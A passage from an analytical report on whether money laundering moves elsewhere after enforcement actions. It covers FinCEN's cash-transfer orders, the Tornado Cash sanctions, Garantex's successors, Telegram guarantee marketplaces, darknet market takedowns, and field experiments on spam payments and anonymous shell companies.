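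Several courts have blocked the first order for particular businesses or areas. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, in *Texas Association of Money Services Businesses v. Bondi*, found that FinCEN had probably acted unlawfully, partly because it had not sought public comment. The judge agreed with the businesses that FinCEN had not considered how cartels would respond. Cartels could use other ZIP codes, Chinese launderers or cryptocurrency, and according to one of FinCEN's own sources, moving $1 million would take about 2,564 average remittances. The government admitted that it had no real information on whether the new reports had produced anything usable.

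In July 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction covering the San Diego area, finding that FinCEN had ignored the cost to businesses. The Institute for Justice, which represents the shop, points out in *FinCEN Renews Financial Surveillance Order Declared Illegal in 9th Circuit* (2026) that FinCEN left out California and Arizona, both in that circuit, when it renewed the order in September.

On 7 December 2026 the appeal court for Texas also ruled against the government. The chief judge wrote that FinCEN had apparently "plucked the number out of thin air" when it chose $200, according to Raw Story's *Deep-red court torches Trump's cartel crackdown over number 'plucked from thin air'* (2026). An internal memo that the government cited listed only two cases of cartels laundering money through such shops, neither on the border. The current order has a higher threshold and exempts businesses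 that the injunctions protect.

FinCEN presented the September 2026 order as a way to give investigators leads and reported no results from the first three orders. The orders create records only in the ZIP codes they cover, and only from the day they begin, so researchers can't use those records to measure displacement by comparing covered shops with uncovered ones nearby. If a courier sends $900 from a covered shop one week and $5,000 from an uncovered shop the next, neither transaction requires one of the new reports. The big transfer companies' own records of what each shop sends could show whether business moved across the ZIP code boundaries.

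## What public blockchains show after closures and sanctions

Because blockchains are public, anyone can add up what a mixer or an exchange received in the weeks before and after a sanction, and then look for similar amounts elsewhere. Transfer companies keep their records private, so outsiders can't check whether a courier near the Mexican border drove to a shop beyond the listed ZIP codes.

It is hard to know who owns each address. Suppose 50 addresses stop paying into a sanctioned mixer and 50 new ones start paying into a rival. The 100 addresses may belong to the same 50 people, to one person or to 100 strangers. Researchers infer who owns an address from habits, such as paying from several addresses at once, and from lists of addresses already identified. Public lists cover only a small share of addresses. Zola, Medina and Orduna (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto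 Ecosystem*, gathered labels for 38 million Bitcoin addresses, only 2.9% of the total. Companies that sell tracing services to banks and police have their own lists, but outsiders can rarely check them, and the companies have a commercial interest in reporting that criminals keep finding new routes.

Zola and colleagues followed 43 people and companies whose Bitcoin addresses were on the American sanctions list. After the sanctions, 21 of them received nothing more at those addresses and 25 sent nothing more. Those sanctioned for cybercrime had moved about $8.3 billion through their listed addresses before the sanctions, and moved about $3 million afterwards. These figures may overstate the decline in their activity, because the study followed only the listed addresses and a new one is free and takes seconds to create. The study could also make some of the 43 look more active than they were,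 because anyone can send a few cents to a sanctioned address without its owner's consent.

Of the labelled addresses that dealt directly with the 43, 97% belonged to exchanges. The study concludes that sanctioned people prefer exchanges to mixers. But more than 90% of the addresses they dealt with had no label, and exchanges are probably easier to label than services that try to stay hidden.

### Tornado Cash

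Tornado Cash is a mixer on Ethereum and several other blockchains. It consists of programs that nobody, including their developers, can change or switch off. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 or 100 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency), and keeps a secret code. To withdraw the same sum later to a new address, he proves that he knows the code for one of the deposits, without revealing which one. Everyone can see both transactions, but not that the same person made them.

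A mixer user's privacy depends on how many other people use the mixer. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, explain that if a pool contains only one person's deposit, any withdrawal must be that person's. If 1,000 people have each made a deposit, the chance that a given withdrawal belongs to a particular depositor is one in 1,000. Each user who leaves therefore slightly reduces the privacy of those who stay.

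The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022, saying that criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion. That figure appears to be the total value of all deposits. Wang, Chaliasos and colleagues (2022), in *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy*, counted deposits of 3.54 million ETH by October 2022, or about $7 billion at $2,000 per ETH. They traced about 5% of this to addresses with a known link to hacks or scams. The true criminal share was probably higher, since many thieves' addresses are unknown, but many users had lawful reasons for wanting privacy.

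On the day of the announcement, 230 addresses withdrew 48,900 ETH. The mixer's main websites went offline, and some exchanges began to refuse money that had passed through it. Brownworth and colleagues found that average weekly deposits on Ethereum fell from 1,184 before the sanctions to 307 between then and December 2023, and that deposits and withdrawals fell by about 72%. In *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025) report that the mixer's activity on Ethereum and two other blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month. It had not recovered by June 2025, three months after the Treasury lifted the sanctions.

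The two studies differ mainly in their estimates of how busy the mixer was before the sanctions. Cristodaro and colleagues write that the Ethereum pools averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week. That rate would make more than 500,000 deposits from January 2020 to the sanctions, but their own count for the mixer's whole life is about 202,000, so 3,800 must be closer to a peak than to an average. The two studies' figures for the period after the sanctions agree fairly well. Subtracting Wang and colleagues' count from the later count by Cristodaro and colleagues leaves about 48,000 deposits on Ethereum between October 2022 and June 2025, or about 340 a week.

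The two studies also seem to contradict each other on how much money stayed in the pools. The New York study found that three of the four Ethereum pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, and concluded that the mixer was still viable. Cristodaro and colleagues found that the pools lost more than two-thirds of their value within 18 months and kept shrinking.

Subtracting withdrawals from deposits gives the balance left in the pools. They held more than 200,000 ETH before the sanctions, about 88,000 by 1 October 2022 (based on counts by Wang and colleagues), and about 148,000 by June 2025 (based on totals from Cristodaro and colleagues). The balance therefore fell by more than half in eight weeks and later partly recovered. The New York study compares the later balances with an average that goes back to January 2020, when the mixer was new and its pools were small, so balances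 "larger than before" are not necessarily larger than in the summer of 2022. The fourth pool, for deposits of 100 ETH, held most of the money. Its average balance fell by about 4,300 ETH, while the other three together gained about 2,400.

Large users also kept making deposits. Between October 2022 and June 2025, the pool for 100 ETH deposits received about 69 a week, down from about 208 a week before then. Over the same period, the four pools together took in some 1.1 million ETH, worth $1.5 billion even at the low price of October 2022. A thief with 2,000 ETH has to make 20 deposits of 100 ETH, which would have been about a tenth of that pool's deposits in an average week before October 2022 and more than a quarter afterwards. To hide among as many other deposits as before, the thief would have to leave the money in the pool about three times as long. Delay was therefore much of the burden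 on users who stayed.

None of these figures measures laundering. Suppose that criminals made 200 of 1,000 transactions and that the total then fell by 72%, to 280. Criminals could still have made 200 transactions, with lawful users making the other 80. Lawful users had more to lose from breaking sanctions and may well have left first, although their departure also left criminals with fewer transactions to hide among.

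Private companies did much of the enforcing of sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash. A transaction on Ethereum takes effect only when someone includes it in a block, and a few companies assemble most blocks. After an American court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, companies that had assembled 89% of the blocks stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Nearly all the remaining transactions went through one company, Titan Builder, which assembled about a tenth of all blocks. Users might have had to wait a minute or two longer, which is little deterrent, but the mixer had come to depend on one company's willingness to include its transactions.

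The lack of a rebound in 2025 also fits the idea that privacy depends on having many users. Anyone who returns early gets poor protection, so each user has a reason to wait for others. But the data end only three months after the sanctions did, which is too soon to say that the users had left permanently.

### Where the mixer's users went

Few other mixers could have taken the users who left. Wang and colleagues found that Typhoon Network, a similar mixer on another blockchain, had almost no deposits in July 2022 and slightly more in August. It had received about $27 million in total, compared with $4.7 billion for Tornado Cash at the same date's prices, so it could have absorbed only a small part of the lost business. Users didn't move to Tornado Cash's own pools on other blockchains either, since those emptied at about the same time. Anyone may copy the program, but a new copy has no existing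 users for a depositor to hide among.

*Topological Analysis of Mixer Activities in the Bitcoin Network* (Zola, Medina and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of sanctioned or closed Bitcoin mixers moved to one called YoMix, and that a group of North Korean hackers made its own mixer. The paper relies on a tracing company's report for this and gives no amounts. Other users may have used bridges, which transfer value from one blockchain to another, or swapped coins privately. Cristodaro and colleagues could not observe private swaps and say the true displacement is unknown.

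Researchers could estimate displacement better by studying thefts from exchanges. The victim usually publishes the thief's first address, so researchers would not have to guess which users were criminals. They could record the first service each thief used to hide the money, and compare thefts before and after August 2022. If half of the thieves had used Tornado Cash before and a tenth afterwards, the services that the later thieves used instead would show where the laundering went.

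### Garantex and its prepared successor

The owners of Garantex, an exchange founded in Moscow in 2019 where people swapped roubles for cryptocurrency, had a replacement ready before police closed Garantex. The United States sanctioned the exchange in April 2022 for handling money from drug markets and ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment. It kept operating for almost three years, often changing its wallet addresses to make its payments harder to trace. On 6 March 2025, police in several countries seized its websites and servers. Tether, the company behind the dollar stablecoin USDT, froze about $28 million that the exchange held.

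*Grinex Emerges as Likely Garantex Rebrand*, by the tracing company TRM Labs, describes preparations that began before the closure. The company that launched A7A5, a new rouble stablecoin, registered in Kyrgyzstan on 13 December 2024, and a new exchange, Grinex, registered there ten days later. Garantex was moving funds into A7A5 by January. Within days of the closure, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were advertising Grinex, which looked nearly identical and had agreed to take on Garantex's customers. Grinex gave them their old balances in A7A5, so customers whose money was stuck in Garantex had a strong reason to move to Grinex even if a rival offered better terms.

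Some rivals may also have gained. Transfers at two other Russian exchanges, ABCEX and Rapira, increased in March 2025. Rapira's kept increasing in April, but ABCEX's fell back. ABCEX had been about as busy in November 2024, so the March increase there may have had nothing to do with Garantex. *Crypto Laundromat*, Baghdasaryan's investigation for the exiled Russian branch of Transparency International, identifies two more successors, Exved and MKAN Coin. Exved arranges payments abroad for Russian importers, and MKAN Coin exchanges cryptocurrency for cash through Telegram.

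Estimates of Garantex's illicit business depend on what counts as illicit. Chainalysis, another tracing company, estimated that Garantex handled about $96 billion from 2019 to 2025, of which at least $1.3 billion, or 1.4%, came directly from crime. TRM Labs says in one passage that 82% of Garantex's volume was linked to sanctioned entities, and in another that Garantex accounted for 82% of the world's cryptocurrency volume linked to such entities. The second claim is easier to believe, because all of Garantex's business after it was sanctioned counts towards the world total, including business from customers who had committed no other offence.

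Estimates of how fully Grinex replaced Garantex vary widely. By April 2025 Grinex had received about $42 million in USDT, compared with the $1.3 billion a month that Garantex had averaged over its life, which suggests that the business had collapsed. Yet about $9.3 billion in A7A5, a new rouble token, moved on Grinex in four months, or $2.3 billion a month, which suggests that it had grown. Both figures could be right if Garantex's old customers moved little of their USDT to Grinex but traded A7A5 heavily.

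### How much A7A5 carried

Estimates for A7A5 as a whole are larger. *Санкційна петля затягнулася* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from 24 Канал, says more than $100 billion passed through it in its first year. In August 2026 the head of PSB, a Russian bank that serves the defence industry, put the total since launch at nearly $140 billion. EconoTimes' *Russian Officials Join Supervisory Council of A7 Payment Network* (2026) reports that FinCEN counted at least $179.1 billion from February 2025 to June 2026. FinCEN's total is higher even though its count stops earlier, perhaps because it includes transfers between the network's own addresses, which a banker would leave out of turnover.

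All three totals could greatly exceed the amount of money that left Russia. Suppose an importer owes a Chinese factory $1 million. He buys $1 million of A7A5 from its issuer and trades it to a dealer for USDT, which he sends to the factory. The dealer then sells the A7A5 back to the issuer. The factory has received $1 million, but the blockchain shows three A7A5 transfers totaling $3 million. Much of this trade also probably came from importers who had never used Garantex. Dividing A7A5's turnover by Garantex's would therefore not give a displacement share.

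In August 2025 the United States sanctioned Grinex, Exved and the company that created the A7A5 token, according to ICIJ's *Cryptocurrency exchange Garantex lives on despite sanctions, new report unveils*, and Britain announced sanctions within days. 24 Канал reports that trading in the token had fallen by 96% by late July 2026. The bank chief's figure of $140 billion is compatible with the view of Elliptic, a British tracing company, that sanctions had almost choked the token, although Staunstrup (2026), in *Rysslands hemliga betalsystem omsätter mer än Swish, trots sanktionerna*, argues that both can't be right. The $140 billion is a running total, which never falls, so it can reach a record in a month when hardly anyone is trading. If $100 billion had moved by early 2026, the remaining $40 billion could have moved in the next few months, before trading nearly stopped.

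Grinex, one of the main places to trade A7A5, stopped operating in April 2026. Its closure may explain part of the 96% fall, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the 2025 sanctions.

The token was also only one of the ways that A7, a payments company, could pay foreign suppliers. A7 International (2026) announced in October that A7 served about 15,000 companies and had processed more than 10 trillion roubles in 2025, roughly $120 billion. It was launching a service that lets foreign customers pay in cryptocurrency while the recipient gets an ordinary bank transfer. In November A7 opened offices in Nigeria and Zimbabwe and planned to expand to other African countries, according to The Moscow Times' *Sanctioned Russian Payments Firm A7 Opens Offices in Nigeria and Zimbabwe* (2026). The fall in A7A5 trading may mean that A7 lost customers, or only that it stopped sending their payments through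 that token. The blockchain doesn't show which of these happened, though A7's own books would.

### Marketplaces where launderers find customers

Huione Guarantee was a Telegram marketplace that connected launderers with customers. For example, a swindler who has persuaded a victim to send $100,000 from a German bank needs someone with a German account to receive the money and pay him in USDT. On the marketplace he finds a merchant who offers this service and has left a deposit with Huione. If the merchant vanishes with the $100,000, Huione can compensate the swindler from the deposit. Huione thus sold the kind of guarantee that dark-web traders lacked, according to Nershi, who argued that this lack made them a poor substitute for exchanges.

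The marketplace belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate. FATF (2026) reports in its July update on cryptocurrency that the group laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025. Its customers included fraud networks, and at least $37 million of the total came from North Korean thefts. In May 2025 Telegram removed the marketplace's channels, and the marketplace closed. Many of its users moved to Tudou Guarantee, a similar marketplace in which Huione had already bought a stake. When Tudou shut down in January 2026, traders moved to Xinbi Guarantee. Telegram had also removed Xinbi's channels in May 2025, but Xinbi's operators had rebuilt them.

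Reports put Tudou's total business at either $12 billion or $24 billion. The larger figure may be double the smaller because it counts money going out as well as money coming in. The counts could also differ because they cover different addresses, since a marketplace's merchants often use their own. Neither total is comparable with the $4 billion for Huione Group, which includes only money that the authorities identified as illicit. Adding Tudou's total to those of Huione and Xinbi would overstate the amount laundered, because the same money can pass through several marketplaces.

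Merchants could move easily because they kept most of what they needed to trade. Telegram had removed the place where the merchant with the German account met his customers, but he still had the account, his USDT and the customers' contact details. He needed only a new group to advertise in and somebody to hold a deposit. Arresting him or closing his account would have been harder to get around.

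### Stablecoin freezes and the response

Huione also responded to a different control, the freezing of stablecoins. The issuer blacklists an address, and the coins there can no longer move. Unlike the closure of an exchange, a freeze leaves the owner unable to send the money through another channel, so the displacement share for the frozen money is 0. *StableAML* (2026), a study of how to detect laundering in stablecoins, puts the total frozen at more than $4 billion in USDT and $1 billion in USDC, another dollar stablecoin. Tether's largest freeze, in January 2026, blocked $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company, according to *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026).

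After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in an address linked to Huione Group, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze. FATF sees a direct causal link between the two events, and their order and the advertising support this. But the frozen funds were less than 1% of the $4 billion the group had laundered, and stablecoin issuers can earn interest on the dollars customers hand over, so Huione may also have had other reasons.

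Nobody could freeze Huione's coin, but its holders depended on Huione to redeem it for dollars. People who switched from Tether's coin to Huione's swapped the risk that Tether would freeze their money for the risk that Huione would fail or refuse to pay. In October 2025 the US Treasury issued an order to cut Huione's group off from American banks. FATF gives no figure for how many people switched.

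Most criminals seem to have stayed with stablecoins despite the freezes. FATF reports that most of the illicit activity identified on blockchains now involves stablecoins, though the true share could be lower because investigators may miss more of the activity in coins designed for secrecy. A launderer can reduce the risk of a freeze by holding stablecoins for an hour rather than a month. *StableAML* describes freezes as raising the cost of crime while pushing criminals towards longer paths that are harder to trace. If a launderer splits $1 million evenly between 20 addresses and an issuer freezes one of them, he loses $50,000, which he may regard as a business expense.

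FATF's update also explains how exchanges in weakly regulated countries get around their lack of banking links. Such an exchange poses as an ordinary customer to open an account at a licensed exchange, then passes its own customers' trades through that account. It trades far more than an ordinary customer would, but careless staff can overlook this because the trades may be only a small part of the licensed exchange's business. Criminals can therefore reach banks through an exchange that has no banking links, which weakens Nershi's argument that unregulated exchanges can't convert large volumes into ordinary money.

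### Darknet markets and the Hansa operation

Darknet markets are websites, reachable only with special software, where people buy drugs and other illegal goods with cryptocurrency. Police have closed many of them, and others have soon replaced them. American agents seized Silk Road, the first large one, in October 2013, and Silk Road 2.0 opened about a month later. When police closed Silk Road 2.0 in November 2014, its sellers could move to two big rivals that had stayed open. Like Huione's merchants, these sellers still had their goods and skills, and many could keep their reputation by using the same name.

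In 2017 police took advantage of darknet market users' habit of moving to another market when one closes. On 20 June Dutch police secretly took over Hansa, one of the larger markets, and kept it running. In early July American agents and their partners closed AlphaBay, the largest. AlphaBay's users did not know whether its owners had run off with their money or the police had shut it, and they looked for another market. According to Europol, the number of new users joining Hansa rose eightfold. For about a month the Dutch police recorded orders and passwords, and collected some 10,000 delivery addresses of buyers outside the Netherlands. They closed Hansa on 20 July and announced the operation.

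Officials in New York had also planned for displacement in 1996, but the couriers they were targeting could choose among many roads, airports and ports. The Dutch police could record every order on Hansa, so users who moved there were worse off than those who had stopped trading.

The operation also made later moves riskier. After an ordinary closure, sellers can assume that any market still open is safe, but after Hansa they had to consider that the police might be running the next one. Taking a new name could protect them, but they would lose the reputation that brought them customers. The effect on the drug trade as a whole is less clear. Other markets remained open, and a seller who stopped advertising under his old name may have retired, started again under a new one or gone back to selling on the street.

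### China's ban and trades between individuals

When a country bans all cryptocurrency exchanges, users have no lawful exchange to move to. In September 2021 China's central bank declared all business in cryptocurrency illegal, including foreign exchanges' services to Chinese residents. People could still trade directly with each other. A buyer finds a seller through a messaging group and sends renminbi by phone, and the seller sends USDT to the buyer's address. An estimated $104 billion moved from person to person in this way.

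Little of this total need be the proceeds of crime. Ten million people moving about $10,400 each would account for all of it. Some would have been investors who still wanted cryptocurrency after the ban, and others would have been savers getting around China's limit on sending money abroad. They broke Chinese rules, but a saver moving lawful wages is quite different from a cartel's broker, even if that broker buys the dollars for him.

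The $104 billion also can't be converted into a displacement share without knowing how much Chinese residents had traded on exchanges before the ban, how much they already traded with each other, and how much both would have grown without the ban. The estimate itself is uncertain, because a transfer between two private addresses looks the same whether the second belongs to the sender or a stranger. FATF tried to measure such transfers worldwide but did not publish a figure because the tracing companies' data differed so much. In its 2026 survey, 58 of 66 countries rated these transfers as high risk, but only 31 of 133 collected any data on their size.

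About 23% of the countries that answered FATF's survey now fully or partly ban cryptocurrency businesses, up from 11% in 2023. Of the 21 with a complete ban, 16 reported acting against illegal businesses, compared with 9 of 17 a year earlier. FATF's summary nevertheless states that countries with bans have made no progress on enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. Authorities can inspect an exchange or cut off its bank account, but they have little chance of finding two people who trade through a private chat.

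### What made replacement quick or slow

The fastest replacements had begun before the closures. Grinex was registered more than two months before police closed Garantex, and Huione had bought into Tudou before Telegram closed Huione's own channels. The authorities had given ample warning in both cases. The United States sanctioned Garantex almost three years before police closed it, and the Treasury proposed cutting off Huione Group shortly before Telegram acted. The sanctions on Tornado Cash, by contrast, seem to have surprised its users. The mixer's token, which lets holders vote on how it is run, had been rising in price until the day before the sanctions, then fell by about 60% within days.

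But surprise can't explain why no full replacement for Tornado Cash appeared in the following years. The reason is probably that users need different things from each kind of service. Grinex customers need someone to give them roubles or dollars, which a new exchange with one rich owner can do on its first day. A marketplace needs merchants and a trusted person to hold deposits, but merchants tend to move as a group and vouch for one another. A mixer needs many users who don't know each other, and they have no way to agree on which mixer to use next. Some of them must also be law-abiding, or exchanges will refuse all funds that come out of the mixer.

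The behaviour of connected firms also mattered. Wallet providers, exchanges and block builders avoided Tornado Cash, even on blockchains with few ties to the United States. Garantex's successors could use Russian banks and offices, and the government there did not want to stop them. Telegram removed Huione's channels but allowed Tudou to operate for months afterwards.

Action against the replacement also seems to have more effect than the first closure. A7A5 thrived for months after police seized Garantex, and its trading collapsed only after Western governments had sanctioned the token's issuer and Grinex had stopped operating. Tudou's users, however, moved to Xinbi. The A7A5 case is also harder to interpret, because A7 may now be making the same payments by bank transfer, where researchers can no longer see them.

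## Test purchases and undercover requests

A blockchain shows where users went after a service closed, but not how many other providers would have served them. Researchers have tested this by acting as customers. One group bought goods advertised in spam emails to find out which banks took the payments. Another asked thousands of firms for anonymous companies and bank accounts.

### The banks behind spam

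In 2010, much spam advertised pills, fake watches and pirated software. The spammers mostly worked on commission for affiliate programmes, businesses that ran the online shops, took the payments and arranged delivery. To accept cards, a programme needed a merchant account at a bank connected to Visa or Mastercard.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), collected almost a billion links from three months of spam and traced many of them to 45 programmes. They then tried to place 120 orders with prepaid Visa cards, and the card issuer identified the merchant's bank for them. Of these orders, 76 were authorised and 56 led to a completed payment.

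The 76 payments went to only 13 banks. Three of these, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. This percentage measures emails rather than sales, so a programme that sent a lot of spam but sold little would count heavily.

Levchenko and colleagues concluded that payment was the spammers' weakest point. A programme that lost a web address could buy another for under a dollar, but few banks would knowingly take such business. The concentration in three banks doesn't prove this by itself, because those banks may just have been the cheapest. A follow-up over the next four months gave better evidence, as many programmes changed banks but only one bank appeared that the researchers had not already seen.

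### What happened when merchant accounts closed

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, extended the purchases to more than two years and 40 programmes selling drugs or software. Of 676 attempted orders, including the relevant earlier ones, 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. The pool of willing banks was therefore larger than it had seemed. After the Latvian bank dropped these sellers and the main Azerbaijani bank took fewer of them, the sellers found other banks in Georgia, Mauritius and China.

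In November 2011, brand owners began using test purchases to get merchant accounts closed. Savage (2013) identifies Microsoft as one of them. The brand owner buys a counterfeit, traces the payment and complains to the card network, which warns the seller's bank. According to Krebs on Security (2012), if the bank does not contest the complaint, it must stop the sales or face escalating fines. McCoy and colleagues obtained data on about 170 complaints against more than 25 programmes. In all but a few cases, the account disappeared within 30 days.

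Some accounts also disappeared without a complaint, which provides a rough comparison. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy from the same programme.

| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 49 (35%) | 3 (9%) | 18 (41%) | 2 (13%) |
| Through a different bank | 66 (47%) | 25 (78%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (50%) |
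| No further success | 26 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 8 (18%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints mainly forced drug sellers to change banks. Their sales ended no more often after a complaint than without one. Software sellers' sales ended about twice as often after a complaint, but this is based on only six cases out of 16.

The table counts accounts rather than money, so it doesn't show what share of the money was displaced. A seller who found a new bank might have sold only half as much. Some sellers in the bottom row may also have recovered later, or refused only the researchers' orders. McCoy (2016) describes how rogue payment processors later built systems to block test purchases while letting real customers through, and shared blacklists of suspected testers. A shop that is still trading therefore looks closed to a blacklisted researcher.

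Messages from the sellers suggest that the software trade suffered badly. In late November 2011 one programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. At least two programmes survived by removing the complaining company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other brands, although a forum user soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed. Another tried taking payments through the merchant account of a Spanish car-rental agency. The complaints did not cause all the disruption, because a Latvian bank used by several software sellers also had difficulties that month for unrelated reasons.

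McCoy and colleagues attribute the greater success against software to persistence. The manufacturer pursued every programme and complained about each new account as it appeared, so even banks that specialised in risky customers had little reason to open one. The software sellers therefore repeatedly bore the cost of switching.

### Why a new account was hard to get

A seller could replace a web address within minutes but needed weeks to set up with a suitable bank, which had to check the applicant and deal with the card network and a payment processor. Even middlemen who let clients use accounts in the middlemen's names needed at least five days. The researchers ordered from each programme only about once a month, so they could not time the gaps between banks precisely. In June 2011 Visa also began requiring banks that signed up new high-risk online sellers to have $100 million in equity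 capital, which ruled out some small banks.

Losing an account was also expensive. An ordinary shop might pay less than 2% of its sales in card fees, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more. The bank also typically held back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, in case customers demanded refunds. A programme selling $1 million of pills a month could have $600,000 held at its bank after 180 days and lose all of it when the account closed. McCoy and colleagues report that the sum at risk often exceeded $1 million.

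Customers made it harder for programmes to do without cards. Cards brought in more than 95% of revenue at one large online pharmacy. Programmes that lost their accounts tried Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin. The attempts with PayPal and Bitcoin apparently failed, probably because customers who didn't want the trouble of using them could find another shop that still took Visa.

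Sellers also lost sales when they tried to avoid test buyers. When one drug programme began asking new customers for photo identification, a spammer complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Some programmes accepted only existing customers, who had provided about 30% of sales at one pharmacy. Others told the bank that they sold groceries or cosmetics. The share of drug payments with a false description rose from about 10% in 2010 to almost 70% by mid-2012. These sellers could still take card payments, but they risked losing the account as soon as the bank found out.

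### Asking for anonymous companies

A spam seller needed a bank that would keep serving him for months, whereas someone who wants an anonymous shell company needs only one firm that will register it without asking who he is. FATF's standards require firms that register companies to identify the real owner.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports two rounds of an experiment that tested whether firms that set up companies change their behaviour when the rules change. In the first round, researchers posed as 21 consultants of various nationalities and sent 7,146 emails to almost 3,800 of these firms. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The second round, ten years later, used about 5,400 emails.

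| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Of the firms that replied in the first round, 22% did not ask for identification. A customer would have had to approach about 11 firms, on average, to find one such firm in the first round and about ten in the second.

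Firms in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD were laxer than those in offshore centres. In the first round, a customer had to approach about ten firms in OECD countries, and more than 25 offshore, to be offered a company without showing identification. Most American firms ignored the emails. Of the 660 replies from the United States, 274 offered a company without identification, 62 asked for some identification and 324 were refusals. A criminal who found Cayman firms stricter after the 2009 reforms could therefore have tried firms in Delaware instead.

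Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) also varied the emails at random in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*. They found that firms were less likely to follow the identification rules if the customer offered to pay extra. Signs of corruption made firms less likely to reply but also less likely to ask for proper documents. Mentioning international law had no significant effect.

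The evidence that rules change behaviour is mixed. In the first round, firms tended to comply better in places with stricter laws, but strictness accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. Measured compliance fell slightly over the following decade, although many governments tightened their laws. The two rounds covered different sets of firms, so the decline may not be real. The new laws also often relied on public registers of owners that did not check the entries, such as the British register, where one owner gave his name as Jesus Christ and his country of residence as Heaven.

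### Asking for bank accounts

An anonymous company is of limited use for moving money until it has a bank account. In their next experiment, described in *Behavioral Institutionalism*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) registered real companies and a trust, then sent 15,563 account requests to about 5,000 banks. They also wrote to some 7,000 firms that arrange accounts for clients. The banks answered 22.7% of the requests.

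Companies from Australia and New Zealand served as the low-risk comparison. Those from Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh signalled corruption, those from Pakistan signalled terrorist financing, and those from the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles signalled offshore secrecy. In some emails, the sender insisted that the owner would not reveal his identity. The companies' stated turnover was $500,000, $3 million or $30 million.

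Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, found that banks refused more often when the customer demanded secrecy or came from Pakistan. The other risk signals made little difference, and turnover made none. The researchers had asked 116 scholars to predict the results, and most expected much larger effects. They suggest that banks follow fixed routines, although the rules require them to weigh each customer's risk.

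For displacement, the proportion of banks that ask for identification matters more than whether they ask risky customers more often than safe ones. A bank that demanded the owner's passport from everyone would be a poor choice for a launderer, even though it treated all customers alike.

Anonymous accounts seem to have been harder to get than anonymous companies. Findley and colleagues' combined results for company and account requests imply that between 2% and 6% of account requests led to an offer without proper identification, compared with 10% of company requests. The account figure is a range because their table and text give different combined totals. But about a third of the banks and other firms that asked for identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's, so a launderer could have sent them an employee's passport.

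### How many lax providers are enough

Even at these low rates, a customer who asks enough firms will probably find one that agrees. If each firm has an 8.7% chance of offering an anonymous company, and firms decide independently, someone who writes to 25 of them has about a 90% chance of at least one offer. If new rules then halved the proportion of lax firms, he could restore that chance by writing to 50, which might take him another afternoon. As long as asking is easy and safe, a control that makes most providers comply may hardly affect access.

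Spam sellers also needed only one willing bank, but each search took them weeks, and they could lose their held-back revenue each time they failed. This difference in time and risk helps explain why card payments are among the harder channels to replace and shell companies among the easier ones. Authorities might therefore achieve more by making each request riskier, for instance by running some of the lax firms, as the Dutch police did with Hansa.

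An emailed offer is an imperfect measure of access. The firm might ask for documents later, or the company might be useless because no bank will serve it. But a real launderer may have a lawyer who knows exactly whom to ask. Failures to reply are also hard to interpret, because about three-quarters of banks had ignored an earlier, harmless enquiry from the researchers. Most of the banks that didn't reply were therefore probably not screening out criminals. None of the experiments measured how much dirty money passes through the providers that made offers.

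### Later payments and cryptocurrency

The spam purchases ended in 2012, before cryptocurrency was in wide use. In 2014 researchers tested a similar control on 60 websites that accepted PayPal payments to knock other websites offline by flooding them with traffic. They tracked the sites' PayPal accounts for about six weeks and reported them to PayPal, which investigated and suspended accounts. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) concludes that such reports can limit sellers' ability to take payments and increase the risk of taking them. PayPal could cut off a seller on its own, whereas a seller dropped by one Visa bank could apply to another.

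A seller who takes cryptocurrency does not need a merchant account, but customers have to be willing to pay with it. Buyers on darknet markets are willing, but they have already taken the trouble to install special software. Someone who clicks on an advertisement for cheap pills may just want to type in a card number.

In sextortion, a spammer threatens to publish embarrassing material unless the recipient pays, usually in bitcoin. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) notes that spammers who sell goods, by contrast, need credible websites and banks that will accept the payments. A frightened victim may learn to buy bitcoin because, unlike a shopper, he can't go to another seller. Spammers who lost their card accounts might therefore have found it easier to switch to sextortion than to persuade shoppers to change how they paid. However, the growth of sextortion wouldn't prove that former pill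 sellers were behind it.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) still describes ways of collecting money as scarce and slow to expand, while accounts and web traffic are cheap. It bases this partly on the spam studies, so it is not independent evidence that collecting money is still a bottleneck now that cryptocurrency is available. Researchers could test whether it is by repeating the test purchases and recording which payment methods each shop offers before and after it loses its card account.

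## Case reports on terrorist groups and sanctioned states

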